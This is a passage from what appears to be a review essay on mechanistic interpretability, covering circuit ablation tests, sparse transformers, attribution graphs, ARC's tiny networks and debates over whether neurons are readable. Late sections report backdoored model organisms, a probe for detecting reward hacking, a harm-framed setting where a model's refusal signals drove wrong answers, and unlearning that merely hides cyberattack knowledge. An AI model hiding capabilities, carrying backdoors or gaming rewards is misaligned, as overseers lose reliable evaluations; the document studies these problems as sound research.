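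The pragmatic case depends only partly on how soon AGI arrives. Google DeepMind's team says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes that long-term progress mostly consists of shorter steps that people can check. Anyone who shares Ngo's view of discovery will reject that premise however far away AGI is.

The two sides also picture networks differently. Google DeepMind's team thinks a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules of thumb that also affect how well it performs. Interpretability's successes have come from the legible part, and the team is content to leave much of the tail unexplained. That is reasonable if dangerous behaviour depends on the legible part, as a deliberate plan probably would, but a partial explanation may miss dangerous behaviour that arises from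 the tail. Gao is betting that researchers can eventually explain the tail as well, which would be much easier if Cammarata is right that networks are already clean.

Finally, Google DeepMind's advice was about what the next researcher should work on, not what the whole field should do. It depended on the belief that too few people were working pragmatically, though even in December 2025 the team found it hard to tell how crowded full reverse engineering was. Since then, Anthropic's team has also moved toward pragmatic work. If the first few people on a neglected approach achieve the most, there is now less reason for another researcher to join the pragmatic work and more reason to keep some people on full reverse engineering.

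## How much of a network has been reverse-engineered?

Researchers have explained a few tiny networks almost completely, and some narrow behaviours in larger ones. For commercial models, they have partial explanations of individual answers. These results are hard to add up because some were tested much more strictly than others.

### Testing a circuit

The basic test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour persists. The outcome depends on what the researcher replaces the ablated activations with.

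Suppose a model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It computes a score and writes a double quote if the score is positive and a single quote if it is negative. Component A adds 2 to the score when the text opened with a double quote and subtracts 2 when it opened with a single quote. Component B adds or subtracts 3 in the same way. Component C adds 10 on every prompt, and the last layer always subtracts 10 to compensate. A researcher wrongly claims that A is the whole circuit.

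Zero ablation sets both B and C to zero. The score is then −8 or −12, so the model always writes a single quote and the circuit fails. But most of the damage comes from removing C, a constant that carries no information about quotes. A circuit can therefore fail under zero ablation because it leaves out such a constant.

Mean ablation fixes this by replacing each component's output with its average. C stays at 10. B averages to zero if both kinds of quote are equally common, so the score is 2 or −2 and the model gets every prompt right. But this makes the test too lenient, because the circuit passes without B, which normally supplies most of the signal.

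Resampling ablation replaces B's output with its output on another prompt, picked at random. Half the time that prompt has the other kind of quote, so B pushes the wrong way with a strength of 3, and A is too weak to overcome it. The model gets only about half the prompts right, which reveals the omission. Resampling is the stronger test because the circuit has to work while the rest of the network sends realistic but misleading signals, whereas averaging removes those signals.

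With B added, the circuit passes mean and resampling ablation but still fails zero ablation because of C. None of these tests checks what B carries. Causal scrubbing, which a group at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, does. If the explanation is that B carries only the type of quote, the researcher can swap in B's output from any other prompt with the same type of quote, and the score shouldn't change. If B also carried the length of the text and a later layer used it, the swap would lower the score. The full method makes such swaps throughout the circuit at once and resamples everything the explanation calls irrelevant. Passing is strong evidence only when the explanation is specific, because a claim that B carries "everything about the prompt" permits no swaps and passes automatically.

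### From two dozen heads to nine connections

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the best-known early circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to reduce attention from the final word to "John", and a third group copies the remaining name.

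That algorithm is sensible, but the circuit is large. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that it contains over two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels (the separate numbers a head works with), and that it leaves the MLP layers unexplained. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, so this one grammatical behavior uses more than a sixth of them.

Leo Gao, who wrote that essay, also led an attempt to get simpler circuits by building a different kind of network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept thinly across the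 network.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an algorithm froze everything outside the circuit at its mean over the training data and searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same overall loss. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, the model did badly on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

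The circuit for closing quoted text has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In its first step, an early MLP layer computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of quote and works as a detector. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

The second step happens in a later attention head. In an attention head, each position has a "key" and a "value", and the current position has a "query". The head multiplies the query by each key to determine how much attention each position gets, then takes a weighted average of the values. In this circuit, the key is the detector's output, the value is the quote type and the query is a positive constant. Suppose the query is 1 and the detector's output is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other positions. The head exponentiates the products of the query and keys, so the opening quote gets e⁵ /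 (e⁵ + 20), or about 88% of the attention. If the value is +1 there and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.88, which raises the score of a double quote.

A second circuit provided better evidence, because the explanation of how it works predicted a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, and one gives 0.05. But two in 80 tokens give only 0.025, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tested long lists, and the model made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests that the explanation describes more than a quirk of sparse networks.

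Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also say that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, neurons picked at random from the rest of the model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

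A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights without tying them to a particular task. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually. The same procedure explained far fewer weights in dense models, including the small language model Pythia-70m.

To connect sparse models to the dense ones people use, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the number that represents quote type in the sparse model, then translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quote where a double one belonged. A second attempt, on a different task, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

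### Tracing circuits in a production model

Anthropic's team accepted looser explanations so that it could study a model that people use. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a "replacement model", a copy of the network in which a more readable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the MLP layers. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs, using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to every later layer.

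The replacement only roughly matched the original. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which made it fairly hard. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, but its reconstruction error was nearly twice as large (21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model).

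To study one prompt, the researchers patch the copy. They fix its attention patterns to those of the original model and add an error term equal to whatever the features fail to reproduce. The patched copy then gives the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, and the matching output does not show whether the two models work in the same way.

From the patched copy the researchers draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from node s to node t is

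A = a × w

where a is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection between them. The links into a feature add up to its total input. If a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1 from a "capital" feature and 1 from error terms, then a fifth of its input has no explanation. Full graphs can have millions of links, so the researchers prune them, typically removing 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

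Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied attribution graphs to Haiku with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph for this prompt showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To check the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

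"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful cases, it says, captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms in the model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When the team gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This gap matters for safety work because people who attack models often use unusual text. The graphs also can't show why a head attends to one position rather than another, because the method fixes the attention patterns in advance. For example, Haiku picked option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku had copied the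 letter from the correct option, but not how it had found that option.

Predictions from the graphs also get worse the more layers they span. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed a feature, the patched copy and the real model responded similarly one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the two changes point in the same direction). The discrepancies grew with each further layer.

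### Wrong answers under harmful framing

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) examined the missing attention step. Haiku correctly answered all 129 of the study's two-option questions. When the researchers put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

There were three obvious explanations. The model might no longer represent the correct answer as correct. It might still select the correct answer but then change it in a late layer. Or something might stop it from selecting that answer at all.

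The first was mostly wrong, because a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. The second was also wrong, because the heads that normally pick out the correct option no longer attended to it reliably.

The evidence supported the third explanation. Under the harmful framing, a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" becomes active in the query of these heads, and features that detect harm are active in the keys. Their product lowers the attention score. In a typical head, this pair's effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature hardly interacts with the correct-answer feature. So the model's selection goes wrong because harm-related signals interfere with it. The accuracy near 50% also fits this explanation, since a model that deliberately picked the wrong option every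 time would have scored close to zero.

Steering against the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. But suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't reliably help, although it should have under the same account. Boosting that feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers think harm detection may be spread over many layers. They also found that error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways they haven't worked out.

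This explanation is much fuller than the earlier graphs could give, and it came with a working intervention. But explaining this one behaviour on two-option questions took a dedicated study, and the Anthropic researchers ask readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting. They didn't report whether a simple steering vector for refusal, computed without circuit analysis, would have restored accuracy just as well. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change behaviour, which could reduce the trial and error in choosing a feature.

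### Taking apart the weights

All the transcoder methods describe activations, which are the results of computation by the weights. A transcoder may reproduce the activations accurately through a different mechanism from the network's. Researchers at Goodfire and their collaborators have therefore tried to split up the weights themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

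They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ Σ u vᵀ

Each term measures how much of the direction v is present in the incoming activation and outputs the direction u in proportion. A second network learns to predict which terms the model needs at each token. Training aims to minimize the number of needed terms while keeping the output the same when any combination of the others is wholly or partly removed.

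"In any combination" makes this stricter than the usual circuit test. Suppose one term adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant in a test that removes everything outside the circuit at once. But removing either alone shifts the score, so under the stricter rule both count as part of the mechanism. Nobody can try every combination, so the researchers tried random ones and also searched for those that did the most damage.

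The result was about 10,000 working terms, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. Many of the terms were readable, and some described attention behaviour spread over several heads, which circuit tracing handles badly. Editing a single term by hand changed how the model predicts emoticons.

They also reported how much of the model's ability survives, using a measure called pretraining compute recovered. The decomposed model scores 10% if it is as good as the original was 10% of the way through its training. The original had a loss of 2.71. With every term in place (but without the remainder), the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, which recovers only 82% of the compute because the last small improvements in training take so much compute. When the researchers randomly weakened the terms that the model supposedly didn't need, the score fell to 27%. When they kept only the needed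 terms, it was between 8% and 12%, depending on the cut-off.

The method did worse against a search for damaging combinations. The KL divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320, by which point the predictions were unrelated. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that no useful description should survive an unlimited search, since an adversary can always combine many tiny effects, but they think much more robustness is possible. For now, the claim that the other terms don't matter is roughly true if one removes them at random but false if one picks them to cause damage.

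The decomposition also left out the embedding table, which holds more than half of this model's parameters, and the researchers traced only a few behaviours by hand.

### Networks with a few hundred parameters

*AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, is at the other end of the scale. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory-focused research group, released it in January 2026 as a challenge to advocates of full reverse engineering. The largest network ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. It had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

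The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. For a list of two, that just means finding the smaller number. The trained network for this has 10 parameters and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's analysis also led to a version with simple weights that is never wrong. It keeps two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which start at zero, and updates them with each input x:

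h₁ ← max(0, −h₁ + h₂ + x)

h₂ ← max(0, h₁ − h₂ − x)

Both updates use the old values. For the list (3, 5), the state is (3, 0) after the first input and (2, 0) after the second. The network scores the first position as h₁ − h₂, which is 2, and the second as h₂ − h₁, which is −2. It only subtracts one input from the other, and it correctly picks the first position.

ARC has an unusually exact standard for full understanding. An explanation should let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC then counts the "surprise" in the explanation, in bits. A yes-or-no check on the weights that could have gone either way adds one bit, and finding that two quantities agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds about 11. ARC also adds any surprise left over in the network's real accuracy. It considers the network fully understood if the total is no more than the number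 of bits of optimisation that training put into it. This limit stops people from passing off a long list of checked cases as an explanation. For the 10-parameter network the total was about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for the amount of training.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One, for example, holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to untangle in this way. Using the same idea, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that was right 99% of the time, but ARC still can't explain how the original network solves the problem.

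ARC also has an easier standard: estimating the accuracy as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. Testing this network on a thousand random lists would give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC would regard an explanation that matched such testing as a major breakthrough.

This standard is arguably the wrong one, since someone worried about deception doesn't need to derive a model's accuracy to the nearest percentage point. A tiny network with no spare capacity may also be more tangled, for its size, than a large one. But large language models can easily do these tasks, so a complete explanation of a large model would have to include how it does them. Anyone who hopes to understand billions of parameters completely should be troubled that a network with only 432 has not yet been fully explained.

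### What stands in the way

Some obstacles, such as self-repair, would remain even with better tools. In the circuit for "Mary and John", GPT-2 Small has backup heads that do little until a researcher removes the heads that copy the name, and then take over part of the job. If a head contributes 3 to the right answer and a backup supplies 2 once that head is removed, the measured effect of removing it is only 1. In the extreme case, either of two heads is enough, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both at once solves this for two heads, but a network with 1,000 heads has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples to test.

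Long reasoning makes reverse engineering harder, as Google DeepMind's team also noted. An attribution graph explains one token, so explaining 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 10,000 graphs, and even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes. A graph might explain why the token "Wait" had a probability of 30%, but whether it appears depends on random sampling. An explanation of the final answer would therefore have to cover other reasoning the model could have generated, as well as what it did generate.

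When a model uses tools, part of the cause of its behavior lies outside the network. If a model runs a search, reads a page and then deletes a file, the page may explain the deletion better than any circuit does. A researcher can hold the page fixed and study the model's response to it, but this explains only one episode. To predict what the model will do next time, she would also need to know what it is likely to find.

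The problem also won't go away if models write less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That leaves less text to explain but more computation inside each pass through the network, and current tools cover that computation only partially.

The last obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so at the current ratio a sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, which only the largest developers could manage. Better software could lower the ratio, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and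 they have had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of prompts that matters for safety, such as those involving deception, would take less computing power. These limits would matter less if Cammarata is right that a network's own neurons are already readable.

### What fraction does anyone understand?

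No developer appears to have published a figure for how much of a frontier model it understands, and there is no agreed way to calculate one.

The simplest measure is the share of prompts on which a method gives useful insight. Circuit tracing did so on about a quarter of prompts, but the judgement was subjective, the model was a small one from 2024, and each insight covered only part of what the model did. The share of features with a plausible label would be much higher, but it would be a nearly useless measure because a label can be wrong and a list of features doesn't explain how they work together.

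Researchers can also measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features rather than error terms. For one example prompt on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.80 on a measure that allows partial credit and 0.61 on one that rewards complete explanations. Both scores are calculated with the attention patterns taken as given, so they overstate how much of the computation has been explained.

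How much of a network counts as explained also depends on how much of its output the explanation has to reproduce. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) found that a small part of a model's network, mostly in the early layers, is enough to reconstruct the most likely tokens in the output distribution. Someone who only wants to explain those tokens can therefore claim a high percentage with fairly little work. Such an explanation is of limited use for safety, because the outputs that people worry about may be ones the model produces very rarely.

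Pretraining compute recovered is the best starting point of these, because it covers the whole output and small differences in loss don't inflate it. An earlier attempt to replace a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features scored 10%, as Bushnaq and colleagues note. But this score measures how well a decomposition works, and a decomposition can work well without anyone understanding its parts. To measure understanding, researchers would have to replace each part with whatever its written description predicts, resample everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation, and measure how much of the compute they recover on a broad range of text. Nobody has reported such a score for a frontier model. It would probably be close to zero, like the scores on Gao's strictest tests.

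This measure averages over ordinary text, so researchers could explain 95% of what a model does and still miss the one behaviour an auditor is looking for.

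## Can a network's own neurons be read directly?

Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders both rely on a second model that researchers train to imitate part of the original network. The second model is expensive to train, never matches the original exactly, and may reach the same result by a different route. Researchers accepted these drawbacks because they thought a network's own neurons were too tangled to study. If the neurons are readable, full reverse engineering can skip a step that introduces much of the error. One commenter on a summary in Africa (2026), *David Africa's Shortform*, points out the immediate benefit that researchers could trace circuits in the raw network without training transcoders.

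In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata argues that a network's neurons can be read directly, which he calls a working hypothesis. He rejects evidence that he helped produce at OpenAI, where he worked before joining Goodfire.

### A second look at the old evidence

If neurons look polysemantic because of superposition, then the things a neuron responds to are grouped almost by accident, and a researcher who knows one of them can infer almost nothing about the others. Cammarata, however, thinks that things usually share a neuron because they have something in common.

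Cammarata now thinks that the well-known cat-and-car neuron in the image model InceptionV1 detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an *MIT Technology Review* article about the dispute.

Another classic example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Such compression is useful only if something recovers the feature, and Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads this combination of neurons. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of nobody who has published one. This is only modest evidence that such circuits are rare, since much of the field moved on to learned features and stopped looking at neurons.

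He also retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, which he attributes to weak tools and a design that made the later layers overflow. He kept the size and training data the same but added design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. In the retrained version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

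The most useful experiment varied the network's size, because the two accounts predict different results. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they have too few neurons to separate them, smaller networks should do this more. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had coarser neurons instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has separate neurons for particular cars. Africa adds that the neurons still seemed interpretable when Cammarata shrank layers to very few of them.

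Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the neurons that still look messy. On this account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that it detected unrelated things. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they also extended to things related to what they already detected.

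A determined person can find some link between almost any two things, so a link found in hindsight may not be real. Watching a neuron develop during training gives better evidence, because the intermediate steps are visible. Predicting early in training what a neuron will respond to next would be stronger evidence still.

None of this contradicts the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which showed that superposition can happen, but not whether it happens in the neurons of real networks. An image model may also be a poor guide to language models, which have to store far more information. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that the residual stream probably does store extra features in overlapping directions, but that the neurons don't. The residual stream needs compression much more, since in GPT-2 Small 36,864 neurons all write to the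 same 768 numbers. Superposition everywhere would also create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. Linsefors also notes that when Goodfire split up a language model's weights, it found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons, which is hard to reconcile with each neuron containing several mechanisms.

If that is right, researchers could read each neuron but would still face overlapping signals in what the neurons send each other.

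### From 1.7% to 90%

The 2023 results for language models were poor. An OpenAI project started by Cammarata had GPT-4 explain GPT-2's neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

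Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, reached a very different result. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related uses. About 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the other 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The poles come from the design of modern neurons. The simple neuron described earlier computes one weighted sum, but a neuron in Qwen computes two, g and u, and multiplies them after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

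a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU returns almost zero when g is far below zero and almost g when g is far above it, so g works as a gate on u. If g is 4, the activation a is about 11.8 when u is 3 and about −11.8 when u is −3. The neuron then adds a times a fixed direction w to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions. Cammarata therefore counts the two signs separately. This is reasonable, but it makes the network look tidier, because a neuron with a different function at each pole counts as two clean poles.

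The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. The 2023 project tested whether a short description could predict more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity, while the new audit counts how many jobs a pole has. A neuron could have one clear job and still vary in strength in ways that no short description predicts.

Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact number, which he kept because early reviewers felt lost without one. It depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit also mistakenly gave this neuron some "unrelated" jobs when it was often just anticipating the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In the sets he checked more closely, he estimates that about 97% of strong activations aren't arbitrary mixtures, though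 these samples were small.

### The companion paper

A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each MLP layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

In their first test, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts to zero for each token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This would make reverse engineering much easier, since researchers could ignore most neurons on any given token.

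However, a 2.9% rise in loss is bigger than it sounds. In Goodfire's weight decomposition, a rise of less than 0.4% was equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. The conversion will differ for other models, but the neurons that Tigges and colleagues removed probably together contribute a fair amount to the model's performance.

The pruning result also came from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a version of the test on 23 open models. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token:

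| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons fell as models got larger in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number rose because larger models have many more neurons in total. The number is the more important measure of sparsity for someone who wants to explain everything a model does on one token.

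inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% left out a "shared expert" that is active on every token. With that included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together brings the figure down to 12%. That is still fairly sparse. A separate check on two other mixture-of-experts models suggested that much of their neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the router sorts tokens. The same may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

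In the companion paper's second test, Tigges and colleagues looked at what neurons do. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" by these connections. Two passages that seem unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare tornado mode. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

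Finally, the researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, then scored the descriptions in several ways. Given only a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage when the alternatives were random text. Random text is a fairly easy baseline. The description "US states" would score well even for a neuron that fires only on Colorado, because most random text mentions no state.

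In the harder simulation test, the researchers removed a neuron, used its description to predict its activation at each token, and put the predictions in its place. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible repair of this kind could have undone. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best repair could undo 0.008, the description would undo about 0.006. The test is close to the one Gao proposed for explanations of features, and 73% is a good score. But the score covers strong activations, and a description that is good enough to replace one neuron may not be good enough when thousands are replaced together and the errors add up.

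In the last test, the agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence that the descriptions capture what makes a neuron fire most strongly, but weaker evidence that they capture where it stops firing.

### What a label leaves out

A description of what makes a neuron fire may not reveal what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its output is the same in both cases. An automated description of when it fires doesn't include the word "John".

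Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons write to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. These results give Cammarata useful support from outside Goodfire, and suggest that part of the field's trouble with neurons came from studying their inputs instead of their outputs.

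Even a correct account of a neuron's inputs and outputs doesn't explain the network. Gao and colleagues studied a bracket-counting circuit whose "open bracket" signal is easy to label correctly, but they predicted the model's mistake from how an attention head averages that signal, which no neuron label describes. The neuron papers are also about MLP layers, which perform only part of a transformer's computation.

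This helps explain why critics and enthusiasts are so far apart. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of ARC thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Hilton's is about explaining a network and Cammarata's is about naming its parts. There is no agreed measure, so 0.01% is best taken as an expert's judgement. ARC does have reason to be pessimistic, because it failed to explain a network with only 16 neurons.

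Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Calling it a hunch was fairer in October, before the companion paper measured some of its claims, but his second criticism still has force. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 needs about 187,000 neurons per token. If the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata doesn't understand are spread evenly among the neurons a model needs, roughly 3,700 to 7,500 of these would be unexplained on every token. The other 180,000 or so would have labels, but someone would still have to work out how they combine.

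Cammarata accepts some of this. He has said that people have taken his claims too far, that the work isn't a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Shone and Dunlap offer a partial answer for factual recall. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so the mechanism is still readable even though it is spread out. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. That seems about right for full reverse engineering, though it may slightly understate how much easier the work could make the first step.

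Other objections concern the evidence for the labels. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence unless the same procedure does worse on something meaningless. Tigges and colleagues rightly include random directions among their baselines.

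The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters wants the tests repeated on gibberish, jailbreaks, odd tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Explanations would be most valuable in these cases, since people can often guess what a model will do with ordinary text. The essay suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku broke down on a scrambled request for malware, so neuron descriptions may also be unreliable on strange inputs.

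### Uses in safety work

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. Goodfire's own recent safety tool doesn't depend on that work. The tool, described in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), uses probes to detect when models cheat to score well on a task.

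The clearest safety results from neurons so far come from the second half of the fellowship project, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap worked with open-weight models and selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

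By the pragmatic standard, that makes neurons a useful fallback. A developer with labelled examples should generally train a classifier, but one worried about a new kind of harm who has no examples yet could look for a suitable neuron straight away.

The project also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models were model organisms, some with backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Fine-tuning mostly seemed to reuse functions the neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The comparison requires a copy of the original model, which developers have but outside auditors may not.

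The result with the most direct consequences concerns "unlearning", which means training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that were supposed to have forgotten material related to cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to release with open weights, because anyone who downloads it can try to undo the hiding. Developers could also detect hidden knowledge without looking at neurons, by briefly retraining the model to see whether the answers come back. Examining the neurons provides an explanation of how the hiding works, which someone would need to design a better method.

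## Do learned features beat simpler methods on measured tasks?

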